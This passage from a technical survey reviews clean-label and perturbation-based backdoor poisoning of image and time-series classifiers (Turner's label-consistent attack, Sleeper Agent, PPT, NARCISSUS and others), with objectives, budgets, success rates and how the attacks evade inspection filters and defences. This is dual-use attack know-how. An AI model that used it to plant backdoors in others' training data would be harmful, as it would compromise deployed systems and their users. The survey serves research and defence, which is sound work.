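The attacker does not need the victim's architecture or data. Turner and colleagues also computed perturbations on a VGG network trained on CINIC-10, a dataset with the same classes as CIFAR-10, and used them against a ResNet. They picked this pair because perturbations transfer poorly between the two architectures. The attack was weaker but still much more successful than the patch alone.

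### Results by budget and poisoning rate

The poisoning rates in these experiments are percentages of the target class. Turner and colleagues tested rates of 0.4% (20 images), 1.5% (75), 6% (300), 25% (1,250) and 100% (5,000).

With "airplane" as the target and 75 poisoned images, the patch alone had a success rate near zero. Adding perturbations of 16 or 32 levels per pixel, or of Euclidean length 600 or 1,200, raised the rate above 70%. The patch therefore did not fool the network by itself in the way a universal perturbation might.

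Larger perturbation budgets made the attack stronger but the labels less believable. Many images seemed to change class at 32 levels or a length of 1,200, but few did at 16 levels or a length of 600. At 8 levels or a length of 300, the images looked much like the originals even side by side. Turner and colleagues therefore chose a length of 300, at which 75 poisoned images gave more than 50% success for half of the classes. Twenty images were too few to improve much on the patch alone.

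The attack had no apparent effect on clean accuracy unless the whole target class was poisoned. In that case, the network relied on the patch so completely that it misclassified every target-class image without the patch, and overall accuracy fell by up to ten points.

### Why perturbations worked better than blended images

Turner and colleagues also used a generative adversarial network (GAN), which produces pictures from short lists of numbers, to make images harder to classify. They found the list that best reproduced a target-class image, moved it 20% of the way towards the list for an image of another class, and generated a picture from the result. This worked better than the patch alone but usually less well than adversarial perturbations.

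They attribute this to the blended images being blurry, with few clear features of any class. In the bird example, such an image might have $c=0$. A patch weight of 2 is then enough to give "bird" a probability of 88%, but a patched dog with $c=-4$ still has a total score of −2 and is classified as a dog. An adversarial perturbation adds evidence for a wrong class, so the network has to learn a patch weight large enough to outweigh it. That weight can then also outweigh a dog's real features at test time.

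An experiment with random noise supports this account. Adding a little Gaussian noise before stamping the patch made the attack somewhat more successful, but adding a lot made it much less successful. Heavy noise erases the picture's content, so the network doesn't learn to favor the patch over that content.

The training loss gives more direct evidence that the network fitted the poisoned images mainly by using the patch. In an attack with 300 poisoned car images, the network's loss on these images was as low as on clean ones, and often lower. When Turner and colleagues removed the patch but kept the perturbation, the loss stayed high throughout training.

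*Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) also offers some theoretical support, using an upper bound on a backdoor's error that Yu and colleagues derived. The bound is lower when a clean model gives the poisoned images a low probability of belonging to their correct class. But this probability does not explain all the results. On a dataset of pet photographs, it rose only from 0.29 to 0.30 when Xiang and colleagues poisoned generated images instead of real ones, while the success rate of one existing attack fell from 18.08% to 4.40%.

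### Fainter patches and data augmentation

A black-and-white square in the corner of a photograph looks odd even when the label is correct. Turner and colleagues therefore tried raising or lowering the pixel values by 16, 32 or 64 levels instead of replacing them. With "dog" as the target class, 75 poisoned images were no longer enough to create the backdoor, but 300 still were.

The attacker can use a fainter patch for training than for the attack itself, because there may be no one inspecting images at test time. With a training patch of 16 levels, whenever that patch succeeded on more than 20% of test images, the full-contrast version succeeded on nearly all of them.

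Data augmentation was a bigger obstacle. Many training programs randomly flip and crop images, which can move the patch or cut it off. With augmentation, the single-corner attack failed for almost every class. Turner and colleagues fixed this by putting the patch in all four corners. With "frog" as the target and at least 300 poisoned images, the attack's success rate exceeded 80%, and it was higher with augmentation than without. They suggest that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, which makes the network rely more on the patch.

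### What an inspector sees

Correct labels make poisoned images less suspicious to a person but do not hide them from a filter. Turner and colleagues tested a dataset containing 300 label-consistent poisoned images with the filter that had exposed mislabelled BadNets ones. One of the 300 ranked among the 20 most suspicious images, but its label looked correct.

The researchers accepted that filters might flag their images. This is likely, because the perturbation is designed to raise a classifier's loss. Ordinary datasets contain many poor pictures, so a reviewer who sees a slightly distorted airplane labelled "airplane" has little reason to remove it. This argument rests on the researchers' own inspection of the images and assumes that the reviewer checks labels one image at a time. Someone who compared the flagged images might notice the repeated patch.

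### Hiding the patch until test time

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2020), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the patch out of the training data altogether. Their poisoned image $z$ looks like an image $t$ from the target class, but inside a network it resembles a patched image $\tilde s$ from another class:

$$\min_z \|f(z)-f(\tilde s)\|_2^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|z-t\|_\infty<\epsilon,$$

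where $f$ gives the features in one of the network's later layers. A classifier that learns to assign these features to the target class will do the same for patched images, although it has never seen the patch.

Saha and colleagues tested this on a pretrained AlexNet, retraining only its last layer to separate two ImageNet classes. They allowed each pixel to change by up to 16 levels and added 100 poisoned images to 800 clean ones of the target class. Averaged over ten pairs of classes, poisoning lowered accuracy on patched images of the other class from 98.7% to 43.7%, while the poisoned network's accuracy on clean images was 98.2%. A BadNets attack using the same number of mislabelled images with the patch visible lowered accuracy on patched images to 42.4%, so hiding the patch barely weakened the attack.

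The method depends on the victim keeping the features that the attacker matched. In a version that used an earlier layer, accuracy on patched images was 50.4% when the victim retrained only the last layer and 64.6% when they retrained the last three.

Souri, Fowl and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agent*, wanted a hidden trigger that would work when the victim trains a network from scratch. Their attack matches training gradients instead of features by minimising

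$$1-\cos\big(\nabla_\theta L_{\text{train}},\,\nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}}\big).$$

$L_{\text{train}}$ is the loss on the poisoned images with their correct labels, and $L_{\text{adv}}$ is the loss on patched images from one chosen source class, labeled as the target class. If the gradients of these losses point the same way, a training step that fits the poisoned images also strengthens the backdoor.

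Because these gradients change as the victim trains, Souri and colleagues retrained their surrogate on the poisoned data four times while computing the perturbations. They also chose to poison the images with the largest training gradients. On CIFAR-10, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and 500 poisoned images (10% of the target class), these two additions raised the attack's success rate from 33.95% to 85.27%. The rate fell to 37.32% at 8/255, and to 24.71% with 50 poisoned images at 16/255. Poisons computed on a single ResNet-18 surrogate succeeded only about 30% of the time against two other architectures.

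### When the network chooses the labels

In the label-consistent attack, an image keeps its correct label however strongly it is perturbed. *Rethinking Backdoor Data Poisoning Attacks in the Context of Semi-Supervised Learning* (Connor and Emanuele, 2022) studies what happens without that fixed label. The attacked network is trained with FixMatch, which uses a few labelled images and many unlabelled ones. When the network's prediction for an unlabelled image is confident enough, FixMatch takes it as a provisional label and trains the network to predict the same label for a heavily distorted copy.

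Connor and Emanuele gave the network 250 labelled CIFAR-10 images and poisoned 500 unlabelled ones from the target class. They report a poisoning rate of 1%, which is the share of the whole training set, but they poisoned 10% of the target class. They added the four-corner patch to every poisoned image and varied the PGD budget.

Without any perturbation, the attack succeeded on 73.7% of test images on average, compared with 32.9% when the same images had fixed, correct labels. The unperturbed attack was unreliable and worked much better for some target classes than others. At a perturbation budget of 8/255, average success rose to 93.6% in semi-supervised training and 82.58% in supervised training.

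Larger budgets continued to help in supervised training but made the semi-supervised attack fail. At 32/255, the network confidently assigned most of the poisoned images to various wrong classes, so the patch appeared with many different labels and predicted none of them. At moderate budgets, enough images kept the target label for the network to start weakly associating the patch with it. The association then grew suddenly, and nearly all the poisoned images switched to the target label, including some that the network had confidently assigned to other classes.

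The useful range is narrow when perturbation strengths are mixed. In an attack targeting cars, Connor and Emanuele perturbed 475 images at 8/255 and 25 at 32/255, which worked slightly better than perturbing all 500 at 8/255. The attack failed when they used 125 strongly perturbed images.

### Later tests of the label-consistent attack

Other researchers have often found the attack much weaker than Turner and colleagues did. *Checkerboard* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) and the papers by Souri and Xiang each use it as a baseline for a new attack. The table gives the baseline's success rate in supervised training.

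| Test | Dataset | Poisoned share of target class | Perturbation budget | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connor and Emanuele | CIFAR-10 | 10% (500 images) | 8/255 | 82.58 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% (500 images) | As originally published | 23.12 |
| Souri and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10% (500 images) | 16/255, including patch | 3.66 |
| Yang and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 0.4% (20 images) | 10/255 | 0.57 |
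| Yang and colleagues | 100 ImageNet classes | 40% (520 images) | 16/255 | 0.13 |
| Xiang and colleagues | Six small datasets | 20% | Tuned to be invisible | 2.43 |

Some of the low success rates are unsurprising because so few images were poisoned. In three of Xiang and colleagues' datasets, 20% of a class is only 20 images, and Turner and colleagues also had little success with that many. But the first three rows all involve 500 images, so the number of poisoned images cannot explain why their success rates ranged from 3.66% to 82.58%.

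The patch probably explains much of the difference. Connor and Emanuele used a conspicuous patch in all four corners, while Souri and colleagues faded theirs to fit the budget. A faded patch can still work, since Turner and colleagues succeeded with 300 images and a patch of 16 levels, but with augmentation they needed the patch in all four corners.

In *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities*, Zhi, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the attack in active learning, where a model chooses which new images people should label. They allowed perturbations of up to 32 levels and poisoned 1% of the available images. On SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, the success rate was around 10% even when they made the model select every poisoned image. A trigger with no effect would also score about 10% if they counted test images that already belonged to the target class. On CIFAR-10, the success rate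 was below 30% for more than half of the target classes.

Zhi and colleagues had much better results with a faint wave pattern over the whole image, which succeeded nearly 100% of the time on SVHN when the model selected every poisoned image. Yang and colleagues added a fixed checkerboard of lighter and darker pixels to 20 CIFAR-10 training images at 10/255, and it then succeeded on 95.72% of test images. On a clean model, the same pattern succeeded on at most 5.20%. Neither trigger needs a separate perturbation to make the images harder to classify. A small patch on correctly labelled images usually needs one, but a pattern covering the whole image may not.

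## A separate perturbation for each image as the trigger

In the label-consistent attack, the perturbation only makes training images harder to classify, and the attacker uses just the patch at test time. An attacker can instead drop the patch and use the perturbation as the trigger. They compute a separate perturbation for each image, aimed at their target label, and put some of the perturbed images in the training set. To make the trained model misclassify an image, they perturb that image in the same way.

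At test time, this attack is an ordinary targeted transfer attack, except that the victim's model has already trained on examples of it. The poisoning may therefore contribute little to a high success rate.

### The objective and what the victim's model learns

Huang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Poisoning-based Backdoor Attacks for Arbitrary Target Label with Positive Triggers*, give the clearest version of the scheme, which they call PPT. The attacker can alter a small share of the training data but has no control over the training. They train an ordinary classifier $f$ on clean data and keep it fixed as a trigger generator. For an image $x$ and a target label $t$, the trigger is

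$$\delta^*(x,t)=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} J_f(x+\delta,\,t),$$

which the attacker approximates with targeted PGD. The perturbed image then replaces the original in the training set, with the label $t$.

In the dirty-label version, $t$ is a random wrong label. The attacker might perturb a picture of a cat towards "dog" and label it "dog", as in the relabelling experiment, except that almost all the other training images are clean. In the clean-label version, $t$ is the correct label, so the attacker pushes a picture of a dog further towards "dog". The loss on that picture is already low and its gradient is tiny, but signed steps ignore the gradient's size, so the perturbation can still use the whole budget. The result resembles error-minimising noise, except that the model used to compute it stays fixed.

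Suppose a normally trained network gives a picture of a cat a score of −5 for "dog", and a perturbation adds a faint dog-like texture that raises the score by 3. The new score of −2 gives "dog" a probability of 12%. Training on poisoned images labelled "dog" makes the network rely more on that texture. If the texture then raises the score by 9, the total becomes 4 and the probability 98%. A patch has no effect on the score in a normally trained network, so training has to create the whole association. Huang and colleagues argue along these lines that perturbations towards the target should be easier for the network to learn as triggers, though they tested the outcome of the attack rather than this mechanism.

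### Positive, neutral and negative triggers

Huang and colleagues classify triggers by their effect on an unpoisoned network. A positive trigger lowers the loss for the target label, a negative trigger raises it, and a neutral trigger leaves the prediction essentially unchanged. Most published triggers, including a patch in the corner, are neutral. The category depends on the image and the target label as well as the pattern. For example, a perturbation that is positive for "dog" may be negative for "cat".

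To compare the three, the researchers trained two networks on clean CIFAR-10 images from different starting weights. They used one to compute the perturbations and the other to measure how often each trigger worked without poisoning. They then poisoned 1% of the training set, wrongly labeling those images as a single target class, and trained a new network.

| Trigger | Success on unpoisoned model (%) | Success on poisoned model (%) |
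|---|---|---|
| Positive: PGD towards the target | 74.82 | 99.91 |
| Neutral: BadNets patch | 0.52 | 99.87 |
| Negative: PGD away from the target | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The patch and the positive trigger ended with the same success rate, but poisoning added 99 percentage points to the patch's rate and only 25 to the positive trigger's. With one target class and 500 poisoned images, a patch is so easy to learn that the positive trigger's higher starting rate gave it no final advantage.

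The network did not learn the negative trigger at all, although all the poisoned images had the target label. This is probably because training on the clean images keeps reinforcing the link between the target class and the features that the perturbation suppresses. Error-maximising poisoning avoids this problem because it leaves hardly any images clean.

### Results with every class as a possible target

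PPT has an advantage over a patch when the attacker wants to choose any target label at test time. In their main experiments, Huang and colleagues spread the poisoned images over all the classes, used a budget of 0.05 (about 13 pixel levels), and tried every wrong label on every test image. They compared this with a patch attack that used a different patch for each target class. The table shows average success rates. The percentages in the headings are shares of the whole training set, and GTSRB is a dataset of German traffic sign images.

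| Dataset | Classes | Patches, dirty-label, 1% | PPT, dirty-label, 1% | Patches, clean-label, 10% | PPT, clean-label, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 10 | 99.32 | 93.13 | 46.28 | 86.83 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.71 | 98.53 | 10.84 | 92.22 |
| GTSRB | 43 | 23.60 | 85.48 | 0.03 | 39.83 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 200 | 0.23 | 22.23 | 0.83 | 24.01 |

The paper's text gives slightly different figures for some of these tests, such as 84.97% for dirty-label PPT on GTSRB and 24.53% on Tiny-ImageNet. Clean accuracy stayed within one point of a normally trained network's. Two other attacks, one that warps the image slightly and one that uses a trained trigger generator, stayed below 11% with dirty labels and below 1% with clean labels.

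The number of examples per target explains much of the pattern. One per cent of Tiny-ImageNet is 1,000 images, or five for each of the 200 labels, and a network is unlikely to learn a new patch from five examples. PPT builds on features that the network learns from the clean images anyway. When Huang and colleagues raised the dirty-label rate to 10%, the patches nearly matched PPT on GTSRB, with 94.25% against 95.12%. On Tiny-ImageNet the patches reached only 5.03%, while PPT rose to 63.52%.

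The attacker does not need to know the victim's architecture. Huang and colleagues used four architectures for both the trigger generator and the victim, and tested all 16 pairings on CIFAR-10. The dirty-label attack had success rates from 87.3% to 99.2%. The clean-label attack depended much more on the choice of generator. Its success rate was at least 86% against every victim with a ResNet18 generator, but only about 60% against the two ResNets with an EfficientNet-B0 generator.

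### How often the same perturbations work without poisoning

In all these tests, some of the perturbed images would have fooled the victim's model even without the backdoor. To find out how many, Huang and colleagues computed ten-step PGD perturbations at a budget of 8/255 on four surrogates. They tested these perturbations on two models with the PreResNet18 architecture, a variant of ResNet18. One was trained on clean CIFAR-10 images and the other with 1% of the images poisoned.

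| Surrogate | Success on unpoisoned model (%) | Success on poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 40.89 | 81.57 |
| MobileNet-V2 | 43.80 | 84.06 |
| ResNet18 | 61.36 | 96.82 |
| PreResNet18 | 75.52 | 96.52 |

Poisoning raised the attack's success rate by an average of 34 points, eliminating between 69% and 92% of its failures, depending on the surrogate. The backdoor is therefore real, but ordinary transfer accounts for at least half of each final success rate.

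This control used a smaller budget than the main experiments, so the clean model's rate was probably higher in those experiments. Poisoning therefore probably accounts for less of some clean-label results than the control suggests. With EfficientNet-B0 as the generator, clean-label PPT succeeded on 60.37% of images against a PreResNet18. Since 40.89% already succeeded without poison at the smaller budget, the poison probably added no more than about 19 percentage points.

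Huang and colleagues ran this control only on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, the increase from 22.23% to 63.52% gives some indirect evidence, because only the amount of poison changed. At least 41 points of the higher figure must therefore come from poisoning, but the lower figure could be mostly transfer.

### From almost all backdoor to almost none

*Impart* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2024) also computes a perturbation towards the target for each image, but looks for the least visible one instead of taking signed steps up to a fixed limit. It adds the perturbation's Euclidean length and a measure of perceived colour difference to the loss. It alternates between pushing the image towards the target and reducing the colour difference until the perturbation stops working. With EfficientNet-B0 as the surrogate and pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, the average length on CIFAR-10 was about 0.5,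 compared with 1.7 for a perturbation that changes every value by 8/255.

Perturbations this small barely transfer. On unpoisoned models, they produced the target label for 17.36% of CIFAR-10 images and 1.50% of CIFAR-100 images. After Zhao and colleagues poisoned 10% of the training set, these rates rose to 98.07% and 99.58%. A perturbation that barely transfers can therefore still become an effective trigger when a network is trained on poisoned data.

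In *Fully Hidden Dynamic Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, Narisada, Hidano and Fukushima (2023) extended the hidden-trigger method of Saha and colleagues. They replaced the visible patch added to images at test time with a perturbation that makes an image's internal features resemble those of the target class. They then perturbed target-class images to resemble these triggered images and added them to the training set with correct labels. The victim fine-tuned a pretrained AlexNet to separate two ImageNet classes.

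With a budget of 16 levels, the attack succeeded on every triggered image, compared with 55.1% for the earlier method. But it also succeeded on 99.8% of images when the model was clean. The next table compares results from the three studies.

| Attack and task | Limit or size of perturbation | Unpoisoned model (%) | Poisoned model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impart, CIFAR-100, one target | Average length about 0.6 | 1.50 | 99.58 |
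| Impart, CIFAR-10, one target | Average length about 0.5 | 17.36 | 98.07 |
| PPT, CIFAR-10, EfficientNet-B0 surrogate | 8 levels | 40.89 | 81.57 |
| PPT, CIFAR-10, PreResNet18 surrogate | 8 levels | 75.52 | 96.52 |
| Narisada, two ImageNet classes | 1 level | 10.0 | 11.3 |
| Narisada, two ImageNet classes | 2 levels | 63.8 | 79.4 |
| Narisada, two ImageNet classes | 4 levels | 99.2 | 99.2 |

At four levels, poisoning made no difference because the perturbation worked almost every time without it. At one level, 100 poisoned images hardly helped. Poisoning clearly mattered at only two levels, and 400 poisoned images then raised success to 90.2%. The success rates on the clean model are probably high because the attacker and victim share a pretrained AlexNet, so the attacker computes features on nearly the same network that the victim later uses.

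Narisada and colleagues also tried a ten-step PGD version, which makes poisoned images by pushing target-class pictures towards the source class, whereas clean-label PPT pushes them towards their own class. This version succeeded more often than feature matching when the training set contained no poisoned images, but less often when it contained 100 or more. The best perturbation for an ordinary attack is therefore not always the best one for a backdoor.

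An attacker who can already fool a clean model gains nothing by tampering with its training data, and a company that cleans its data in response will remain just as exposed. The clean-model column is needed to identify such cases, because without it every attack in the table with a final rate near 99% would look like an equally strong backdoor.

### What the baseline means for defence tests

The clean-model rate is also the baseline for judging a repair. Removing a corner-patch backdoor should bring the success rate close to zero. With a PreResNet18 surrogate and a budget of 8/255, a perfect repair of PPT would still leave the success rate near 75%, because the perturbation also works on a model that never had a backdoor. Lowering the rate further requires robustness to adversarial examples, which most backdoor defences are not designed to provide.

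Huang and colleagues tested PPT against six defences. STRIP mixes an input with other pictures and checks whether the predictions stay unusually stable, while the spectral signatures method checks for outliers among a network's internal features. Neither separated triggered images from clean ones. Fine-pruning, which removes neurons inactive on clean data, lowered accuracy on clean images as well as the attack's success. Neural Cleanse was unsuited to this attack, as the researchers acknowledge, because it searches for a small patch leading to a single target class.

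Two repair methods stopped most of the attacks but sharply reduced the model's clean accuracy. Neural attention distillation, which retrains the network under the guidance of a fine-tuned copy, cut dirty-label success from 98.53% to 7.19% and clean accuracy from 94.22% to 38.76%. Adversarial neuron pruning left 28.45% success and 67.41% accuracy. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar loss when they applied distillation with its default settings to Impart, as CIFAR-10 accuracy fell to 35.20%. These losses may reflect unsuitable settings as much as the strength of the triggers. The 7.19% success rate is also far below PPT's clean-model baseline, so distillation did more than remove the backdoor.

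### Literal FGSM triggers

PPT takes repeated signed steps, and Impart uses none. Published backdoors that use a single FGSM step as the trigger seem to be rare. *Revisiting Backdoor Attacks on Time Series Classification in the Frequency Domain* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) applies both targeted FGSM and PGD to time series, such as sensor readings, in a setting where the attacker controls the training. In its preliminary comparison, PGD succeeded on average 62.0% of the time on the UWave dataset, compared with 44.8% for a fixed burst of noise, but these figures do not show how well a single step works.

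Huang, Zhang and colleagues attribute the weak results to triggers that disturb frequencies the network is not very sensitive to. Their attack, FreqBack, concentrates on the sensitive ones and exceeded 90% on average. The small number of inputs may be another reason. Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Time Series*, point out that time series usually have fewer values than images, which makes it hard for a trigger to be both effective and inconspicuous. This fits the derivation of FGSM, where the gain is a sum over all inputs.

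The label "FGSM" can also mislead. The time-series paper cites a 2020 attack by Nguyen and Tran as an example of FGSM triggers on images, but that attack trains a separate network to produce its triggers.

In federated learning, many participants train copies of a shared model on their own data, and a server combines their updates. The closest example in this setting, *PerDoor* (Alam, Sarkar and Maniatakos, 2022), used the basic iterative method, which takes repeated steps, with budgets of 0.05 to 0.1 to make the model classify CIFAR-10 airplanes as frogs. The attacker also edited weights that changed little between training rounds and contributed little to ordinary accuracy. Over 5,000 rounds after a single poisoned update, the attack's success rate averaged 10.5 times that of a patch.

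Some of that persistence would exist without a backdoor. A network can forget a patch as training continues, but an adversarial perturbation may keep fooling each new version of the model. Alam and colleagues found that adversarial examples without the weight editing also lasted reasonably well, though not as well as with the full method. The comparison with a patch therefore overstates how much the weight editing achieved.

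### What a single step would gain and lose

Replacing ten-step PGD with a single step would save very little time in preparing poisoned data. Huang and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 trigger generator for 300 epochs on 50,000 images, which takes about 15 million gradient computations, counting one per image per epoch. Perturbing 500 images with ten-step PGD takes another 5,000, and a single step would save 4,500 of those.

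Speed matters more at test time if the attacker has to alter a live stream of data. A one-step attack needs a tenth as many gradients as a ten-step attack, but a trained generator network can output a trigger in one forward pass without computing any. Jiang and colleagues train such a generator for time series. *FTA* (Qiao, Liu and colleagues, 2023) trains one for federated learning, updates it as the shared model changes, and reports success rates above 98%. The generator takes time to train, but it can learn a better trigger than a single gradient provides. This may be why literal FGSM triggers are so uncommon.

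The loss in strength is harder to predict. In experiments by Fowl and colleagues, single-step poisons did much less damage than multi-step ones, which suggests that networks learn less from them. But label leaking suggests that a network can sometimes recognise a class from a single signed step. In the linear example of label leaking, when the class used to compute the step has a low probability, its weight vector enters the gradient almost in full. Triggers for the same target should therefore have much in common, which would help the victim's model learn them.

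Yin, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *FFCBA* that adversarial noise varies too much from image to image for a network to learn it reliably from correctly labelled data. When they extended two existing clean-label noise attacks to every target class, the average success rates were only 11.13% and 15.3%. Their own attack uses generators trained to give the triggers for each class similar features. A fair test of FGSM would compare one step with ten at the same perturbation budget and poisoning rate, and also test both on a clean model.

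For a linear model with only two classes, the FGSM step towards a given class is the same for every image, apart from clipping. *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers* (2020) defines an attack as sample-specific only if any two different images receive different triggers, so single-step triggers for such a model would not qualify.

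## One fixed perturbation as the trigger for all images

In a deep network, FGSM steps towards the same label differ from image to image, so an attacker who uses them as triggers has to compute a new one for every input. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one pattern, adds it to some of the training images, and later adds it to any image they want the model to misclassify. The network should also learn this trigger more easily, because it is the same in every poisoned image.

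### Building one perturbation from many images

Let $g_i$ be the gradient of the target class's log-probability at image $x_i$. For that image alone, the targeted FGSM step is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(g_i)$. If one change $\delta$ has to serve $N$ images, its average first-order gain is

$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i\cdot\delta=\bar g\cdot\delta,\qquad \bar g=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} g_i ,$$

and the best choice within the budget is $\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(\bar g)$. The attacker averages first and takes the sign afterwards. The gain, $\epsilon\|\bar g\|_1$, is at most the average gain of $N$ separate steps, because gradient entries with opposite signs cancel.

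Suppose two two-pixel images have gradients $(1, 0.2)$ and $(-0.5, 0.4)$, and the budget is 1. Separate steps gain 1.2 on the first image and 0.9 on the second. The average gradient is $(0.25, 0.3)$, so the shared step raises both pixels. It gains 1.2 on the first image but loses 0.1 on the second, for an average gain of 0.55, compared with 1.05 for separate steps.

A single shared step also relies on FGSM's linear approximation, which can be inaccurate when the loss is curved, so attackers build the perturbation gradually. They add the current perturbation to one image or a small batch, compute an update, add it to the perturbation, and clip the result to the budget. They then repeat this with more images.

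Liao, Zhong and colleagues (2018), in *Backdoor Embedding in Convolutional Neural Network Models via Invisible Perturbation*, adapted a method of this kind by Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues. They wanted a mask $v$ that would move images from one source class $c$ to a target class $t$. For a source image that the surrogate does not yet assign to $t$, let $d$ be the target's score minus the source's, and $w$ the gradient of $d$ with respect to the image. Under a linear approximation, the smallest Euclidean change that brings $d$ up to zero is

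$$\Delta v=\frac{|d|}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$

If $d=-2$ and $\|w\|_2^2=4$, the change is $w/2$, which raises $d$ by 2. This is the basic step of the DeepFool attack. Liao and colleagues repeated it on each image in turn, added the result to the mask, and clipped every entry of the mask to the budget. They passed through the source class many times. Unlike a signed step, this update changes each pixel in proportion to its gradient entry. Images that already cross the boundary add nothing to the mask.

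### A dot pattern against a computed mask

For comparison, Liao and colleagues made a trigger that needs no model. It raises one pixel in every 2 × 2 block by a fixed amount, which produces a regular grid of faint dots. They tested both triggers at 10 pixel levels on German traffic signs, using five pairs of classes, such as "no entry" signs to be classified as "ahead only". The attack was dirty-label. They computed the mask on a surrogate model whose architecture differed from the victim's.

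The table gives average success rates for networks trained from scratch. The poisoned images made up between 1.7% and 4.7% of the training set. The attacker took the images to poison either from the victim's training data or from a separate collection.

| Trigger | Source of images | 4,000 poisoned | 6,000 | 8,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computed mask | Training data | 94.84 | 96.58 | 97.15 | 97.64 |
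| Computed mask | Separate collection | 88.13 | 90.61 | 89.13 | 91.60 |
| Dots | Training data | 72.14 | 62.86 | 93.21 | 88.22 |
| Dots | Separate collection | 22.02 | 48.02 | 54.48 | 50.85 |

The mask lowered clean accuracy by less than half a percentage point, and the dots lowered it by up to one point. Liao and colleagues also poisoned the updates to a model already in use. In those tests, the mask succeeded on 85% to 96% of images and lowered accuracy by up to 1.2 points, while the dots succeeded on 51% to 88% and lowered it by up to 3.2 points. Across both kinds of test, the success rate exceeded 90% in 18 of 24 settings for the mask and in one of 16 for the dots.

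Liao and colleagues think that networks learn the mask more easily because they already partly recognise it. They note that, with a large enough budget, such a mask would cause the wrong label without any poisoning. Their main comparison has no unpoisoned control at 10 levels, so ordinary transfer may explain some of the mask's lead.

That lead also disappeared on other data. When the researchers poisoned updates to a pretrained CIFAR-10 network, both triggers exceeded 98%. On MNIST, ten poisoned images with dots of a single pixel level were enough for nearly 100%, so they did not test the mask.

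AdvDoor, a 2021 attack by Quan Zhang and colleagues, also combined a universal perturbation with wrong labels. According to *Silent Killer* (Lederer, Maimon and Rokach, 2023), the attacker computes a perturbation that makes a surrogate model classify source-class images as the target class, adds it to those images, and relabels them as the target. The paper reports success rates of 96% to 100% for AdvDoor on CIFAR-10, but doesn't give the perturbation's success rate on unpoisoned models.

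### Which images to compute the trigger on

Clean-label attacks with an arbitrary patch can fail on harder data. Zhao, Ma and colleagues (2020) found in *Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks on Video Recognition Models* that the label-consistent attack, which uses a fixed patch, succeeded 78.2% of the time on CIFAR-10, 43.7% on CIFAR-100 and 1.1% on UCF-101, a collection of short videos of 101 human actions. They poisoned 30% of the target class in each case.

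They therefore computed the patch. For a mask $m$ covering the bottom right corner and a pattern $p$ inside it, they minimised the target label's loss over videos from all the other classes:

$$\min_p\sum_i J\big((1-m)\odot x_i+m\odot p,\;t\big),\qquad p\leftarrow p-\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\Big(\nabla_p\sum_{i\in B}J\Big).$$

The trigger is a patch of 20 × 20 pixels in a 224 × 224 frame, built up over 2,000 updates. Each update applies the targeted FGSM step to a gradient summed over a batch $B$ of ten random videos. The perturbation is not limited to a small budget, so the patch is plainly visible. The attacker needs the training data and the victim's architecture. With 30% of the target class poisoned, or 0.3% of the whole set, the attack succeeded on 82.2% of videos. Across ten target classes, its success rate ranged from 70.2% to 91.3%, while that of the fixed patch never exceeded 3.8%.

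The success rate stayed above 60% when 20% to 70% of the target class was poisoned, but fell almost to zero at 100%. Zhao and colleagues suspect that a network trained without clean videos of the class never learns the features that the patch imitates. When Turner and colleagues poisoned a whole class with an arbitrary patch, the network relied on the patch completely. This contrast is good evidence that a computed trigger depends on features of the class itself.

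Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022), in *NARCISSUS*, computed their trigger on images of the target class instead. Starting from pictures that already belong there, they looked for the change that makes a surrogate $f$ still more confident:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ \sum_{x\in D_t}J_f(x+\delta,\,t),$$

where $D_t$ is the attacker's collection of target-class examples. Each update averages the gradient over a batch, subtracts a multiple of it without taking the sign, and clips the result to the budget. The researchers ran 1,000 such updates.

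The attacker needs no examples of the victim's other classes. To attack CIFAR-10, Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate on Tiny-ImageNet, which shares no classes with CIFAR-10, and then fine-tuned the surrogate on birds for five epochs. They argue that a direction towards the middle of a class depends little on where its boundaries with other classes lie, so the trigger should carry over to other models. The attack's success rate was at least 82% across nine pairings of surrogate and victim architecture. Even a surrogate trained only on Tiny-ImageNet gave a success rate of 85.88%.

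The attack succeeded with few poisoned images. Altering 25 CIFAR-10 images, which is 0.5% of the target class and 0.05% of the training set, gave a success rate of 97.36%. Altering 50 images gave 85.81% on Tiny-ImageNet, and altering three images of the target person gave 99.89% on a collection of celebrity photographs. Pixel values in the training images changed by at most 16 levels, but Zeng and colleagues tripled the trigger's strength at test time, raising that limit to 48 levels.

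### Making the training images favour the trigger

Even with a computed trigger, a model can learn to rely on the picture's own content instead. Zhao and colleagues addressed this as Turner and colleagues had, by using PGD to perturb the target-class videos before adding the patch. This raised attack success on UCF-101 from 61.1% to 82.2%.

In *Silent Killer*, Lederer and colleagues first used the basic iterative method to compute a universal perturbation that moves images from a source class to the target class. Adding it directly to correctly labelled training images was unreliable. On MNIST, with a perturbation budget of 64/255 and 600 poisoned digits (1% of the set), the attack's success rate averaged 78.72% over all 90 pairs of classes, but only 24.65% for turning a 3 into a 1. They suspect that the attack fails where the ordinary features are easy to learn.

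Their second stage uses the gradient alignment of Souri and colleagues. Each poisoned image has its own perturbation $\delta_i$, which starts as a copy of the trigger and then changes by

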